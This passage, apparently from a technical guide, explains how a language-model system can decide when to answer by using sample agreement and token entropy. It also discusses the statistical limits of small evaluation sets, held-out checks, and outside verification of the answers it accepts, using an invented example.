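The system could then answer only when the samples agree and token-level entropy is in the lower half. It would answer 30% of questions and pass the rest to a person or a larger model. If ranking by answer length left four errors in the better half, compared with three for entropy, that difference would be no reason to prefer entropy.

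A hundred questions are enough to reject a bad method but too few to confirm a 10% error rate. If the method answers 30 of them and gets three wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 2% to 27%. With 30 errors in 300 answers, the interval would narrow to about 7% to 14%, but at the same 30% coverage the user would need to label 1,000 questions. The final check should also use questions that were not used to choose the score or the cut-off, since otherwise the chosen method will look better than it is.

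If no score separates right from wrong answers in the tied group, the user needs evidence from outside the model. Kossen and colleagues note that checking answers against a search engine or database doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty being accurate, though it adds cost and delay and may work less well for errors of reasoning. In the invented example, the user could limit that cost by checking only the 30 accepted answers, which include three errors that both scores missed.
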